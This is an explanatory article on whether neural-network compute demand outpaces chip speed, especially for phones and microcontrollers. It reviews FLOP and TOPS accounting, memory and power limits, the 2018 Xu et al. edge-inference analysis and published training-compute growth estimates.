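# The Gap Between Neural Network Compute Demand and Hardware Speed, and What It Means for Phones and Embedded Devices

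## What a neural network needs from a chip

A deep neural network (DNN) is a program made of many layers of simple arithmetic, and the numbers in that arithmetic come from data instead of from a programmer. DNNs recognise faces in photographs, turn speech into text and help cars stay in lane. The language models behind chatbots are also DNNs. A network can run in a data centre, while the user's phone only sends the question and displays the answer. It can also run on an edge device, which is a phone, car, camera, circuit board or microcontroller (a single-chip computer found in sensors and household appliances) that does the arithmetic itself.

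Researchers have argued for years that the computation used by leading networks grows faster than the speed of the chips that run them. Many writers expect this difference in growth rates, called the speed gap, to matter most on edge devices, which have little power and memory. Testing the argument requires care with units, because several of the quantities involved have similar names.

### One layer, worked by hand

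Sze, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks*, write the calculation behind each output of a layer as a weighted sum:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The x values are the inputs, the w values are weights, b is a constant, and f is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns every negative number into zero. Without f, a stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear calculation. The weights and constants are the network's parameters.

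A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, in which every output depends on every input, has 1,000 × 1,000 weights, or about a million parameters (the 1,000 constants are too few to matter). Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the layer performs a million multiply-and-add steps each time it runs. Each step is two floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, so the layer performs two million FLOPs per run.

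The memory the layer occupies depends on how many bits store each parameter. At 32 bits, or four bytes, it takes 4 megabytes, at 16 bits it takes 2, and at 4 bits it takes half a megabyte. Storing the numbers in fewer bits is called quantisation, and it loses some precision. Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Inference at the Edge*, describe the loss in going from 16 bits to 4 as minimal for language models that follow instructions. The model they tested on phones, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters, so it needs 3 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 0.75 at 4.

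A convolutional layer, the usual building block for images, slides a small grid of weights across the picture and reuses it at every position, so a few parameters can generate a lot of work. Zhang, Wijerathne and colleagues (2022) ran several small networks on microcontrollers in *Power-Performance Characterization of TinyML Systems*, and two of them show the contrast with fully connected layers, which use each weight once. Their image classifier occupies 98.5 kilobytes and needs 12.5 million multiply-and-add steps. Their detector of faulty machine sounds, whose layers are all of the fully connected kind worked through above, occupies 277 kilobytes and needs only 264,000. The number of parameters determines how much memory a network needs, but it is an unreliable guide to the amount of work when networks differ in design.

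Language models read and write text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and an ordinary model uses nearly all its parameters once for each token. Qwen 2.5 1.5B therefore needs roughly three billion FLOPs per token. The chip must also fetch those parameters from memory for each token, so memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, often limits how fast language models run on phones.

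### Two ways of counting

Comparisons of FLOP counts from different papers can easily be off by a factor of two. *A Highly Effective Low-Rank Compression of Deep Neural Networks with Modified Beam-Search* (2021), a paper on shrinking networks, notes that there is "no clear consensus" on whether to count a multiplication and an addition as two operations or one.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, put VGG-19, an image-recognition network from 2014, at 19.6 billion FLOPs, counting each multiply-add as one operation. Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2021), in *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference*, count each multiply-add as two operations and arrive at 39.3 billion. Chip makers also count it as two, so anyone who divides a chip's advertised speed by a paper's multiply-add count will make the chip look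 twice as fast as it is. A trend line that mixes the two conventions can also rise or fall by a factor of two because of the counting difference alone.

### Work, speed and advertised speed

Work is counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), and a chip's speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s). Dividing the work by the chip's peak speed gives the shortest time the chip could take.

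Phone makers usually advertise a related figure, TOPS, or trillions of operations per second, for the NPU (neural processing unit), the part of the chip built for neural network arithmetic. Qualcomm's *A guide to AI TOPS and NPU performance metrics* (2024) gives the formula:

TOPS = 2 × number of multiply-and-add units × clock frequency ÷ 1 trillion

An NPU with 10,000 such units running at 2 billion cycles per second would be rated at 40 TOPS. At that rate, the million-parameter layer would take 50 billionths of a second.

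A chip's TOPS rating is an upper limit on its speed. Qualcomm, which sells these chips, acknowledges that makers generally quote the rating at peak clock frequency and that memory and software also affect what a user experiences. The rating also depends on the number format. TOPS normally refers to 8-bit whole numbers, and chips process numbers with fewer bits faster. According to *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), by the research group Epoch AI, Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip reaches about 495 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers, 990 trillion on 16-bit numbers and 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers. In a later post, Qualcomm (2025) also distinguishes dense from sparse figures. A dense figure assumes that the chip performs every multiplication, while a sparse figure includes the speedup from skipping zeros, which helps only if the network contains many of them.

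Delivered speed is lower than peak speed, often much lower. Epoch AI estimates that training typically uses 20% to 70% of the peak. The shape of a layer alone can make a large difference. On one microcontroller, Zhang and colleagues timed a layer with 295,000 multiply-and-add steps at 66 milliseconds and a layer with 590,000 at 40 milliseconds. The smaller layer had too few input channels for the software to use the processor's instructions for handling several numbers at once, so the processor did most of that layer's arithmetic one step at a time.

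### Memory capacity and memory bandwidth

Besides arithmetic speed, a chip provides memory capacity, the number of bytes it can hold, and memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second the processor can read from or write to main memory. Any one of these can limit a network while the others are underused.

A network can run only if it fits in the chip's memory and storage. The four microcontroller boards that Zhang and colleagues tested have 128 to 384 kilobytes of working memory and 1 megabyte of permanent storage for the program and its parameters. The million-parameter layer does not fit in that storage at 32 or 16 bits per parameter. At 8 bits it would fill the storage, leaving no room for the program. At 4 bits it fits, if the software supports 4-bit numbers. The layer would take up a tiny fraction of the memory in a phone with 8 or 12 gigabytes.

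Memory bandwidth determines how long the arithmetic units are idle while data arrives. If a memory delivers 50 gigabytes per second and the layer uses 8-bit parameters, reading the layer's 1 megabyte takes 20 microseconds, about 400 times as long as the arithmetic on the 40-TOPS chip above. Designers reduce this delay by placing small, fast memories next to the arithmetic units, which helps most when a network reuses its weights, as convolutional layers do. Bandwidth has long tended to improve more slowly than arithmetic speed, which engineers call the memory wall.

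### Training and inference

Training sets a network's parameters. The computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the right answer, works backwards through the layers to find how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts each one slightly. It repeats this over many examples. Inference uses the trained network to produce an answer, which takes only the first of these steps.

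Training demands more of a chip than inference does. Sze and colleagues point out that training must keep every layer's intermediate results for the backward pass and generally needs more precise numbers, so many of the savings from quantisation apply only to inference. But a developer trains a network once, and its users may run it millions of times. Desislavov and colleagues cite an estimate that inference accounts for up to 90% of the total cost.

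For edge devices, the relevant quantity is almost always the computation needed for inference. The number of chips used to train a language model does not change how much computation a phone needs to run it. This matters for the speed gap because much of the evidence on growing demand concerns training, and training computation can rise rapidly through more data or longer runs without increasing the computation needed to run the finished network.

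### Power and heat

Every operation uses energy, nearly all of which becomes heat. The speed a chip can sustain for minutes at a time therefore depends on its power budget in watts (joules per second) multiplied by the number of operations it performs per joule. If two chips are equally efficient, one that is allowed a hundred times the power can perform a hundred times as many operations per second.

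Power budgets vary widely. At the low end, Zhang and colleagues measured a microcontroller that used 5.1 millijoules over 46 milliseconds to check a sound for two spoken wake words, or about a tenth of a watt. Sensors that must run for long periods on a small battery have to average far less, in the range of milliwatts or even microwatts, according to the survey *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* (2025).

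Tummalapalli and colleagues tested two phones, a Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra and an iPhone 16 Pro, which draw less than 1 watt when idle and about 10 to 12 watts at most. Phones have no fan and must not become too hot to hold, so when the chip passes a temperature threshold, software lowers its clock frequency and the network slows down. A car's driving computer can draw much more power, from some tens of watts to a few hundred depending on the design, because the car can carry a fan or a liquid cooling loop.

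Data-centre chips draw the most power. It is usually measured as thermal design power, the heat that the cooling system must remove during sustained operation. *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance* (2026) reports 700 watts for the H100, and *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) gives 1,800 watts for Nvidia's newer Rubin. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives around 1,000 watts as typical of a single AI chip at full load. Part of the progress in data-centre chips has come from supplying each one with more power. Phone makers cannot do the same, which is a reason to be wary of applying data-centre trends to phones.

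### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

Moore's law is the observation, first made by the engineer Gordon Moore in 1965, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, in its best-known form every two years. For decades, chips could use the extra transistors with nearly no increase in power, for a reason that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to its capacitance (roughly, the charge it must move for each volt) times the square of the voltage times the frequency. When a transistor's dimensions shrink by a factor of 1.4, its capacitance and voltage can both fall by 1.4 while its frequency rises by 1.4, which halves its power. Twice as many transistors now fit in the same area, so the chip runs faster and gets no hotter. This stopped working in the mid-2000s because transistors leak current when the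 voltage drops too far, so designers could no longer lower it at each step. With the voltage fixed, the same shrink leaves each transistor's power unchanged and doubles the chip's heat. Designers responded by holding clock frequencies roughly steady and using the new transistors for many arithmetic units side by side, for specialised blocks such as NPUs, and for arithmetic with fewer bits. Transistor counts kept rising, but heat increasingly limited how many transistors a chip could use at full speed at once.

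### From doubling times to yearly growth

Writers on both networks and chips tend to report growth as a doubling time. If a quantity doubles every d months, its yearly growth factor g is

g = 2^(12/d)

Epoch AI's data page *AI chips* lists a doubling time of nine months for the total computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter, which is growth of about 2.5 times a year (2^(12/9)). This rate reflects both the number of chips sold and the speed of each chip.

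The speed gap is the ratio of two such factors. If the work in leading networks doubled every year and chip speed doubled every two years, demand would grow by 2 times a year and speed by about 1.41 times, so the gap would widen by about 1.41 times a year. After ten years it would be 32 times as large. Small errors in either doubling time also compound.

### The claim and its three parts

The strongest common version of the speed-gap claim is that leading networks need more computation every year, and that this need grows faster than chips improve. Meanwhile, people increasingly want to run networks on phones, cars and sensors, where power and heat limit chips the most. On this view, those devices therefore cannot run the networks their users want at an acceptable speed, and they fall further behind each year. *Bringing AI To Edge* (2020), a survey of methods for fitting networks onto small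 devices, starts from such a "computational gap" and gives it as the reason many edge systems do not perform as well as expected.

The argument that phones and embedded devices face a compute gap combines three claims that need different evidence. The first is that demand for compute grows faster than hardware speed. Testing it means comparing two rates, and the result can depend on whether the comparison uses the largest networks of each year or those in common use, whether it covers training or inference, and which chips it includes. The second is that inference is moving to devices. This is a claim about what people and companies do, so trends in chip speed can't establish it. The third is that devices fall short, which can be tested by measuring how much time and power particular networks use on particular hardware.

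The largest networks could outgrow every chip on the market without affecting phone owners, if smaller networks did what the owners wanted. A microcontroller can be too small for a useful network today even if chips are improving faster than networks grow. To conclude from the growth of the leading networks that phones will fall behind, one must also assume that the networks people want on a phone grow at the same pace.

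## The 2018 comparison of image-recognition networks with edge chips

*Scaling for Edge Inference of Deep Neural Networks* (*Nature Electronics*, 2018) put the speed-gap claim in its standard form. Xu, Ding and colleagues assumed that edge devices would have to run the most accurate image-recognition networks of the preceding years. They compared those networks with chips from the same period and concluded that two gaps were widening, one in computing speed and one in the energy used by memory.

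### How the comparison works

The authors ran no networks and timed no chips. They gathered published figures for both sides and drew them as charts.

Most of the networks come from the ImageNet competition, in which programs sorted photographs into categories. The usual measure was top-five error, the share of photographs for which the right category was not among a program's five best guesses. The leading designs cut this error by about 30% a year. Xu and colleagues charted how many operations and parameters each network needed to reach its error rate.

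The hardware falls into three groups. Graphics processing units (GPUs) were designed for drawing images but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs) have circuits that the customer can reconfigure after manufacture. Application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), such as Google's TPU for neural networks, do one kind of job. The paper plots each chip's performance density, measured in operations per second per square millimetre of chip area. It argues that if density stalls, only a larger chip can run a larger network at the same speed, and it rules out larger chips for edge devices because of their power use and cost.

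### The performance gap

AlexNet, the network that won the competition in 2012, needs 1.4 billion operations per image and has a top-five error of 16.4%. VGG-19, from 2014, needs 38 billion and has an error of 7.32%. Cutting the error by a little more than half therefore took 27 times as much work. (These counts treat a multiply-add as two operations, as chip ratings do.)

Xu and colleagues found that the density of high-end GPUs stayed flat from 2011 to 2014, while manufacturers remained on one process generation, then roughly doubled with the next. Chip makers label these generations in nanometres, and a smaller number means more tightly packed transistors. When NVIDIA moved to 12 nanometres in 2017, the authors saw a "minor drop" in density, which they attributed to the area taken up by larger memories and faster connections. ASICs reach higher peak densities than GPUs or FPGAs because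 their designers can leave out whatever the job does not need. But the authors expected all three kinds of chip to stop improving in density when Moore's law ended, "at around 5 nm".

### The energy gap

In their second comparison, on memory, Xu and colleagues used the number of parameters as a stand-in for the number of memory accesses. They plotted the parameter count against error rate, where it also rises exponentially, alongside the number of bits a memory can deliver per nanojoule (a billionth of a joule).

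The comparison covered two types of memory. SRAM sits on the processor chip and takes up a lot of area per bit. DRAM is the cheap bulk memory, usually on separate chips. According to the paper, an SRAM access is 100 to 1,000 times more energy-efficient than a DRAM access. DRAM's efficiency improved from 2012 to 2015, but the paper reported that shrinking transistors stopped helping after that.

At 100 bits per nanojoule, a mid-range value on the paper's chart, reading 100 million 8-bit parameters once takes 8 millijoules. At 30 images a second, this uses about a quarter of a watt, or about one watt with 32-bit parameters. That is negligible in a data centre, but significant for a phone that draws at most 10 to 12 watts and too much for a battery-powered sensor.

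The energy comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, for two reasons. First, the SRAM line on the chart shows the Moore's-law trend, according to the caption, rather than measurements. Second, energy use does not rise smoothly with the number of parameters. A network small enough to fit in SRAM avoids most of the energy that DRAM would use, so shrinking a network a little can save a lot of energy.

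### Errors on one axis, years on the other

The main weakness of the argument is that it compares two charts with different horizontal axes, error rate for operations and year for density. Xu and colleagues did not calculate a growth rate for either. They compared the charts by eye and declared it "clear" that hardware could not keep up.

Even with dates attached to the networks, the growth rate depends heavily on which ones are chosen. From AlexNet to VGG-19, operations grew 27-fold in two years, or about 5.2 times a year. ResNet-152, a more accurate 2015 network on the same chart, needs 11.3 billion multiply-adds according to He and colleagues, who designed it. That is about 22.6 billion operations, well below VGG-19. From AlexNet to ResNet-152, growth is about 2.5 times a year. Both rates are faster than any chip trend, but the first is about double the second, and over five years the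 resulting totals would differ by a factor of more than 30.

The units do not match either, since the network figures are per image and the chip figures are per second. Comparing them requires the number of images the device must process each second, which the paper does not give. At 30 images per second, VGG-19 needs 1,140 billion operations per second. At 20 billion operations per second per square millimetre, typical of a 2017 GPU using 32-bit numbers, that takes 57 square millimetres of chip running at peak speed. At one image per second, it takes about two. The charts alone cannot show whether there is a shortfall, because that depends on the application.

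### Networks that broke the trend

The paper's charts contain several exceptions. GoogLeNet, released the same year as VGG-19 (2014), reached similar accuracy with far less computation by using several smaller paths in parallel. MobileNet and ShuffleNet, both designed for phones, make fewer errors than AlexNet with fewer operations.

Xu and colleagues addressed this. They plotted networks with this kind of "structural optimization" as a separate group and noted that, within the group, operations again rose as errors fell, down to Inception-v4 in 2016 with an error of 3.08%. On this reading, better design reduces the operations needed once, and then they rise again as errors fall further. They also cited mathematical results that set upper and lower limits on the size a network needs to approximate a function to a given accuracy. These limits grow steeply as the permitted error shrinks. They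 said only that this "partially supports" their observation, which is fair, because such results cover whole classes of functions, including ones that are hard to approximate, and give little indication of how large a network must be to recognise photographs.

The answer holds for someone who always wants the lowest error available, but not for someone who wants a fixed level of accuracy, which is the more common case on a phone. In the second case, the exceptions follow the general trend, because the work needed for a given error rate fell from one design to the next. (A separate section covers later measurements of this effect.) The paper's chart of parameters over time has a similar problem. It includes industrial networks that nobody proposed to run on an embedded board and that are several orders of magnitude larger than any of the academic ones.

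### What chip area leaves out

Performance density is convenient because chip makers publish area. As a measure of what a device can afford, it has three weaknesses.

A chip's density, meaning its computing speed per square millimetre, depends on what the chip is designed to do. *The xPU-athalon* (2026), a comparison of AI chips, finds that Groq's processor has 0.11 times the density of NVIDIA's H100, and SambaNova's SN-40 has 0.40 times. Groq keeps a network's weights in SRAM on the chip, which takes up area but gives very high memory bandwidth relative to capacity. By the reasoning of the 2018 paper, such a chip is a step backwards, although its makers gave up density on purpose. Xu and colleagues blamed the drop in 2017 on the V100's extra memory and connections, which are a milder case of the same choice.

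Compute density also depends on which parts of a chip the area includes. *ADiP* (2025) describes a research design for a grid of arithmetic units that reaches 6.2 trillion 8-bit operations per second per square millimetre on a 22-nanometre process. The H100 reaches about 2.4 trillion on a far newer one. The research figure covers only a small block that multiplies matrices, whereas the H100 figure covers the entire product, including its caches, memory controllers and links. The 2018 density chart puts laboratory designs and commercial GPUs on one axis, so this difference in area explains part of the spread between them.

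Chip area is a poor predictor of power draw. The V100 and the H100 are almost the same size, at 815 and 814 square millimetres, but the V100 draws 300 watts and the H100 draws 700. Much of the H100's gain in speed per square millimetre came with more heat from the same area.

### Did density stop rising?

Any test of the forecast has to specify the number format first, because the 2018 chart did not, and this was already a problem. LaptopMedia's *More info about the new NVIDIA Tesla V100 GPU* lists the area and 32-bit speed of several GPUs on that chart. Dividing speed by area gives about 9 billion operations per second per square millimetre for the 28-nanometre GTX 980 Ti, 26 billion for the 16-nanometre GTX 1080, 17 billion for the 16-nanometre P100 and 18 billion for the 12-nanometre V100. The V100 is therefore lower than the GTX 1080, a gaming card, but slightly higher than the P100,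 the data-centre chip it replaced.

At 16 bits, density more than quadrupled in the year for which the paper reported a decline. The V100 introduced tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of 16-bit numbers in one step. The density increase follows from the inference speeds in Larkin's *NVIDIA Volta Architecture* (2018), 21 trillion operations per second for the P100 and 120 trillion for the V100, and from the P100's area of 610 square millimetres, given in AnandTech's *NVIDIA Volta Unveiled*. Larkin's slides also show how much such comparisons depend on what is measured. They list the V100 as 1.5 times as fast as the P100 on ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 6 times as fast for inference and 12 times as fast for training. The training ratio compares the new chip's 16-bit speed with the old chip's 32-bit speed.

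NVIDIA's data sheet for the V100 lists 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The H100 of 2022 reaches 990 trillion at 16 bits and 1,980 trillion at 8 bits. NVIDIA's current chip, Rubin, went into full production in 2026. Its specifications list 4,000 trillion at 16 bits, 17,500 trillion at 8 bits and 35,000 trillion at 4 bits, not counting any gain from skipping zeros.

Rubin's area has to be estimated. NVIDIA describes the chip as two "reticle limited" dies (separate pieces of silicon in one package), so each is about as large as a chip-printing machine can expose at once. That limit is 26 by 33 millimetres, according to *ASML throws weight behind bigger EUV masks* (van Gerven, 2024). The two dies therefore cover at most 1,716 square millimetres, so the densities for Rubin below, in billions of operations per second per square millimetre, are minimum values.

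| Chip | Area (mm²) | Power (W) | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 815 | 300 | 153 | – | – |
| H100 (2022) | 814 | 700 | 1,220 | 2,430 | – |
| Rubin (2026) | at most 1,716 | 1,800 | at least 2,330 | at least 10,200 | at least 20,400 |

A dash means that the chip's tensor cores do not support that format. At a constant 16 bits, density rose about 8-fold from the V100 to the H100 and at least 1.9-fold from the H100 to Rubin, a total of at least 15-fold over nine years. The forecast was wrong, because density kept rising from the H100, made on a 5-nanometre-class process, to Rubin, which is made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*.

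Transistor density also kept rising after Moore's law was expected to end. Dividing transistor counts by area gives 26 million transistors per square millimetre for the V100, 98 million for the H100 and at least 196 million for Rubin. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit density grew about as fast as the number of transistors. The larger increase from the V100 to the H100 was about twice what the transistors alone would explain, presumably because of higher clock speeds and more chip area for tensor cores.

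One claim from the 2018 analysis, that computing density stalls between process generations, has held up well. Between the H100 and Rubin, NVIDIA sold the Blackwell B200, whose two dies together measure 1,600 square millimetres (Scheffler, Benz and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI*). It performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 2,800 billion per square millimetre, only about 16% more than the H100, which uses a closely related process. NVIDIA got most of the speed gain by doubling the silicon, the option that Xu and colleagues ruled out for edge devices.

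From the V100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed per watt rose about 5.3-fold, roughly a third of the gain per square millimetre. The smaller gain is the relevant one for a phone maker who cannot raise the power budget. Even so, the old networks now need little chip area. At the H100's 8-bit density, running VGG-19 at 30 images a second would take about half a square millimetre at peak speed, compared with the 57 square millimetres calculated above for 2017.

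### How much of the gain is smaller numbers

Comparing the V100 at 16 bits with Rubin at 4 bits gives a density gain of at least 133-fold. The change of format accounts for a factor of nearly 9, and progress at a fixed format accounts for the remaining factor of 15. Starting from the V100's 32-bit figure, as the 2018 chart appears to do, gives a gain of more than 1,000-fold.

A multiplier for shorter numbers needs fewer transistors, so more multipliers fit on the chip. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, note that halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed. In *ADiP*, the same grid of units delivers 6.2, 12.4 and 24.8 trillion operations per second per square millimetre with 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit weights, respectively. NVIDIA's white paper on the H100 attributes the chip's sixfold advantage over its predecessor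 to 22% more processor blocks, a doubling from better tensor cores, another doubling from the 8-bit format and a factor of about 1.3 from a higher clock speed.

The split is less clear for Rubin. It is almost 9 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, though the lower precision should only quadruple its speed. Rubin has dedicated circuits for low-precision work, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), so the same silicon could probably run faster at 16 bits if that were the priority.

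The format gain is a real saving for anyone whose network still works at 4 bits, as many language models do, but it is misleading as a forecast. Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise "Huang's law", a popular rule for the progress of NVIDIA's chips, because it mixes formats from 16 bits down to 4, which makes its estimate nearly double their own. They think it implausible that such gains can continue.

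### The remedies and what became of them

Xu and colleagues devote much of their paper to surveying ways to narrow the gaps without waiting for better transistors, some in hardware and some in the networks themselves.

Several of the paper's hardware ideas are now common. Google's TPU already used a systolic array, a grid of arithmetic units that pass data directly to their neighbours instead of going back to memory each time, when the paper was written. The paper also recommends moving memory closer to the arithmetic units. The least radical way is to stack DRAM chips and mount them next to the processor. The first version of the V100 had 16 gigabytes of this memory, and Rubin has 288. A more radical approach keeps the whole network on the processor chip. The paper cites DaDianNao, a research design that cut energy 150-fold this way but required a larger chip. Groq's processors and Cerebras's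 CS-3 follow a similar principle with SRAM.

Smaller number formats have had the most visible success. By 2018, Google's TPU and NVIDIA's inference instructions used 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA has since added support for 8-bit floating-point numbers with the H100 and 4-bit ones with Blackwell.

Commercial hardware now supports a limited form of sparsity, which means removing connections that contribute little and skipping multiplications by zero. The paper cites work in which pruning removed 89% of memory accesses and 67% of operations. That cut in operations would make a network about three times as fast at best. Commercial hardware requires the zeros to follow more regular patterns. Since 2020, NVIDIA's tensor cores have supported a pattern in which at least two of every four neighbouring values are zero, and using it raises Rubin's rating from 35,000 trillion to 50,000 trillion operations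 per second. ServeTheHome reports NVIDIA's claim that most models need no changes to use this pattern.

Computing inside memory has progressed more slowly. In these designs, the memory cells that hold the weights also perform the multiplication, often by adding electrical currents, so the weights never have to move. Xu and colleagues listed the obstacles, including the overhead of converting between analogue and digital signals and the small size of the arrays built by then. *MXFormer* (2026), a recent design of this kind, reaches up to 14.5 trillion operations per joule on an old 22-nanometre process, against 4.5 to 9 trillion for a Blackwell GPU, but it is a research accelerator for one family of networks. Spiking networks, which imitate the brief pulses of nerve cells, have had even less influence, and none of the NVIDIA chips above uses them.

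The remaining proposals change a network's mathematics. Low-rank approximation replaces one large table of weights with two thin ones, and the paper reports speedups of 2 to 4.5 times with a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy. Fourier transforms turn convolutions into simpler multiplications, which is of little use to language models because their layers are mostly fully connected.

The authors thought that these remedies would "only delay" the widening of the gaps, and that closing them permanently would take something fundamentally different, perhaps modelled on the brain. They estimated that the brain was more than 100,000 times as energy-efficient as the networks of the day. They were right that smaller number formats, at least, can help only up to a point. A weight needs at least one bit, so a chip that already works in 4 bits can halve that number only twice more.

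## Trend lines for the computation that models use

Xu and colleagues compared network growth with slowing chip improvement by eye, without calculating either rate. From 2018 on, other researchers fitted growth rates to dated lists of models. Their estimates for recent years range from about 2-fold to 27-fold growth per year, mostly because they chose different models and years. Nearly all of these estimates are for training, whereas a phone only runs trained networks.

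### From a list of models to a growth rate

A trend line starts with a list of models and an estimate of the FLOPs that went into training each one. Developers often leave that number out of their papers, so analysts reconstruct it. OpenAI used two methods for *AI and compute* (2018), the blog post that made such trend lines famous. One method counts operations:

training FLOPs = multiply-adds per example × 2 × 3 × number of examples × passes through the data

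The factor of 2 converts multiply-adds into FLOPs. The factor of 3 covers the forward pass plus the backward pass, which takes about twice as much computation. AlexNet's forward pass uses 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, so training it on 1.2 million images, 90 times each, took about 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs.

The other method estimates computation from the hardware and the training time. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two GPUs, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s. OpenAI assumed that the GPUs reached a third of their peak and got 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. The two methods agreed less closely for a 2016 project that trained 12,800 small networks in search of a good design, giving 1.9 × 10²¹ and 2.8 × 10²¹ operations. OpenAI aimed for estimates within a factor of two or three of the true value.

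The analyst then plots the logarithm of each estimate against the model's publication date and fits a straight line:

log₁₀(training FLOPs) = a + b × year

Steady exponential growth appears as a straight line when the base-10 logarithm of compute is plotted against the year. If the line's slope is b, compute grows by a factor of 10^b each year. A slope of 0.7 means that compute grows 5 times a year, or doubles every 5.2 months. When the data span nine or ten powers of ten, an error of a factor of two in one estimate has little effect on the slope. The choice of models has a much larger effect, as six models from Epoch AI's list can show.

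| Model | Published | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (images) | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
| ResNet-152 (images) | December 2015 | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| BERT-Large (language) | October 2018 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |
| GPT-3 (language) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| GPT-4 (language and images) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 (language and images) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

A line through all six models gives growth of 5.7 times a year. The three oldest give 2.9, and the three newest give 4.3. ResNet-152, BERT-Large and GPT-3, which cover 2015 to 2020, give 8.9. Swapping one model can change the growth rate as much as choosing different years. ResNeXt-101, an image network from the same year as BERT-Large, took 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train. If it replaces BERT-Large among the three oldest models, the rate rises from 2.9 to 5.6 times a year.

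### The figures that people usually cite

OpenAI reported that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of about 11.5-fold per year. This computation grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing program that DeepMind published in 2017. Moore's law would have given a 7-fold increase over the same period.

OpenAI fitted its trend line to results that were relatively well known, "used a lot of compute for their time" and came with enough detail for an estimate. The second condition selects models by the quantity that the line is supposed to measure. OpenAI listed some important results that used modest computation separately and left them out of the fit. One was the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. Training it took about 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, slightly less than the VGG image network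 of 2014. A list of models chosen for their influence instead of their computation could have shown no growth over those three years.

The estimate for the end point, AlphaGo Zero, is also in doubt. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, about 1,400 times AlexNet's total. That implies growth of 4.2 times a year between the two programs, compared with 12 times on OpenAI's estimate. The difference probably comes from the treatment of the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself to generate training data, which took far more computation than adjusting the network's parameters.

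OpenAI's trend stopped holding soon after the post appeared. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the computation used in the largest training run had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Lohn and Musser (2022), in a report also titled *AI and Compute*, projected the cost of continuing to double every 3.4 months and concluded that developers could not sustain it.

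Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 models from 1952 to 2022. Each had to advance the state of the art and meet at least one test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations. Before 2010, training computation doubled every 21 months, roughly in line with Moore's law, which means it grew by a factor of 1.5 a year. From 2010 to 2022 it doubled every 5.7 months, a factor of 4.3 a year. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a separate line to a group of very large models, starting with AlphaGo in 2015, for which computation doubled every 9.9 months, a factor of 2.3 a year. They picked this group by looking at the chart and chose a statistical threshold afterwards, and they acknowledged that other interpretations were possible.

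Most of the disagreement with OpenAI comes from the different years the two studies cover. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their list to OpenAI's period, September 2012 to December 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months.

*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the steepest growth rates. It reports that from 2018 to 2022, the training computation of leading Transformer models grew 750-fold every two years (27-fold a year), and the number of parameters grew 410-fold every two years (20-fold a year). The parameter trend excludes recommendation systems, which can have enormous numbers of parameters.

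Much of this speed comes from the starting point. Transformer language models were still small in 2018. GPT-1 took 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train, about 1/480 of what ResNeXt-101 took in the same year. Over the next few years, the largest training runs grew, and language models also caught up with them. That catching up could happen only once. If the 750-fold growth had continued from Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and NVIDIA published in October 2021, the largest run in July 2025 would have used about 400 times as much computation as Grok 4's. The trend in model size had already stopped holding by the end of the period it covers. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and PaLM, which Google released nearly two years later, has 540 billion, about three times as many.

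### The current estimate

Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, which covers models up to May 2024, examines how much the growth rate depends on which models are included. "Notable" models meet criteria much like Sevilla's, while "frontier" models were among the ten largest by training computation at their release. Before June 2020, training computation grew 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times for frontier models. Among language models, it grew 9.5 times a year for all notable ones since 2017, but only 5.0 times a year for the ten largest after mid-2020. For frontier models since 2018, it grew 4.2 times a year without two versions of AlphaGo and 3.3 times with them. Epoch AI settled on 4 to 5 times a year as the best summary.

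Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated in November 2026) reports that the computation used by frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), a total increase of about 10,000-fold. It counts a model as frontier if it was among the five largest at the time of its release.

| Source | Years | Models | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2012–2018 | Well known, with heavy computation for their time | 11.5× | 3.4 months |
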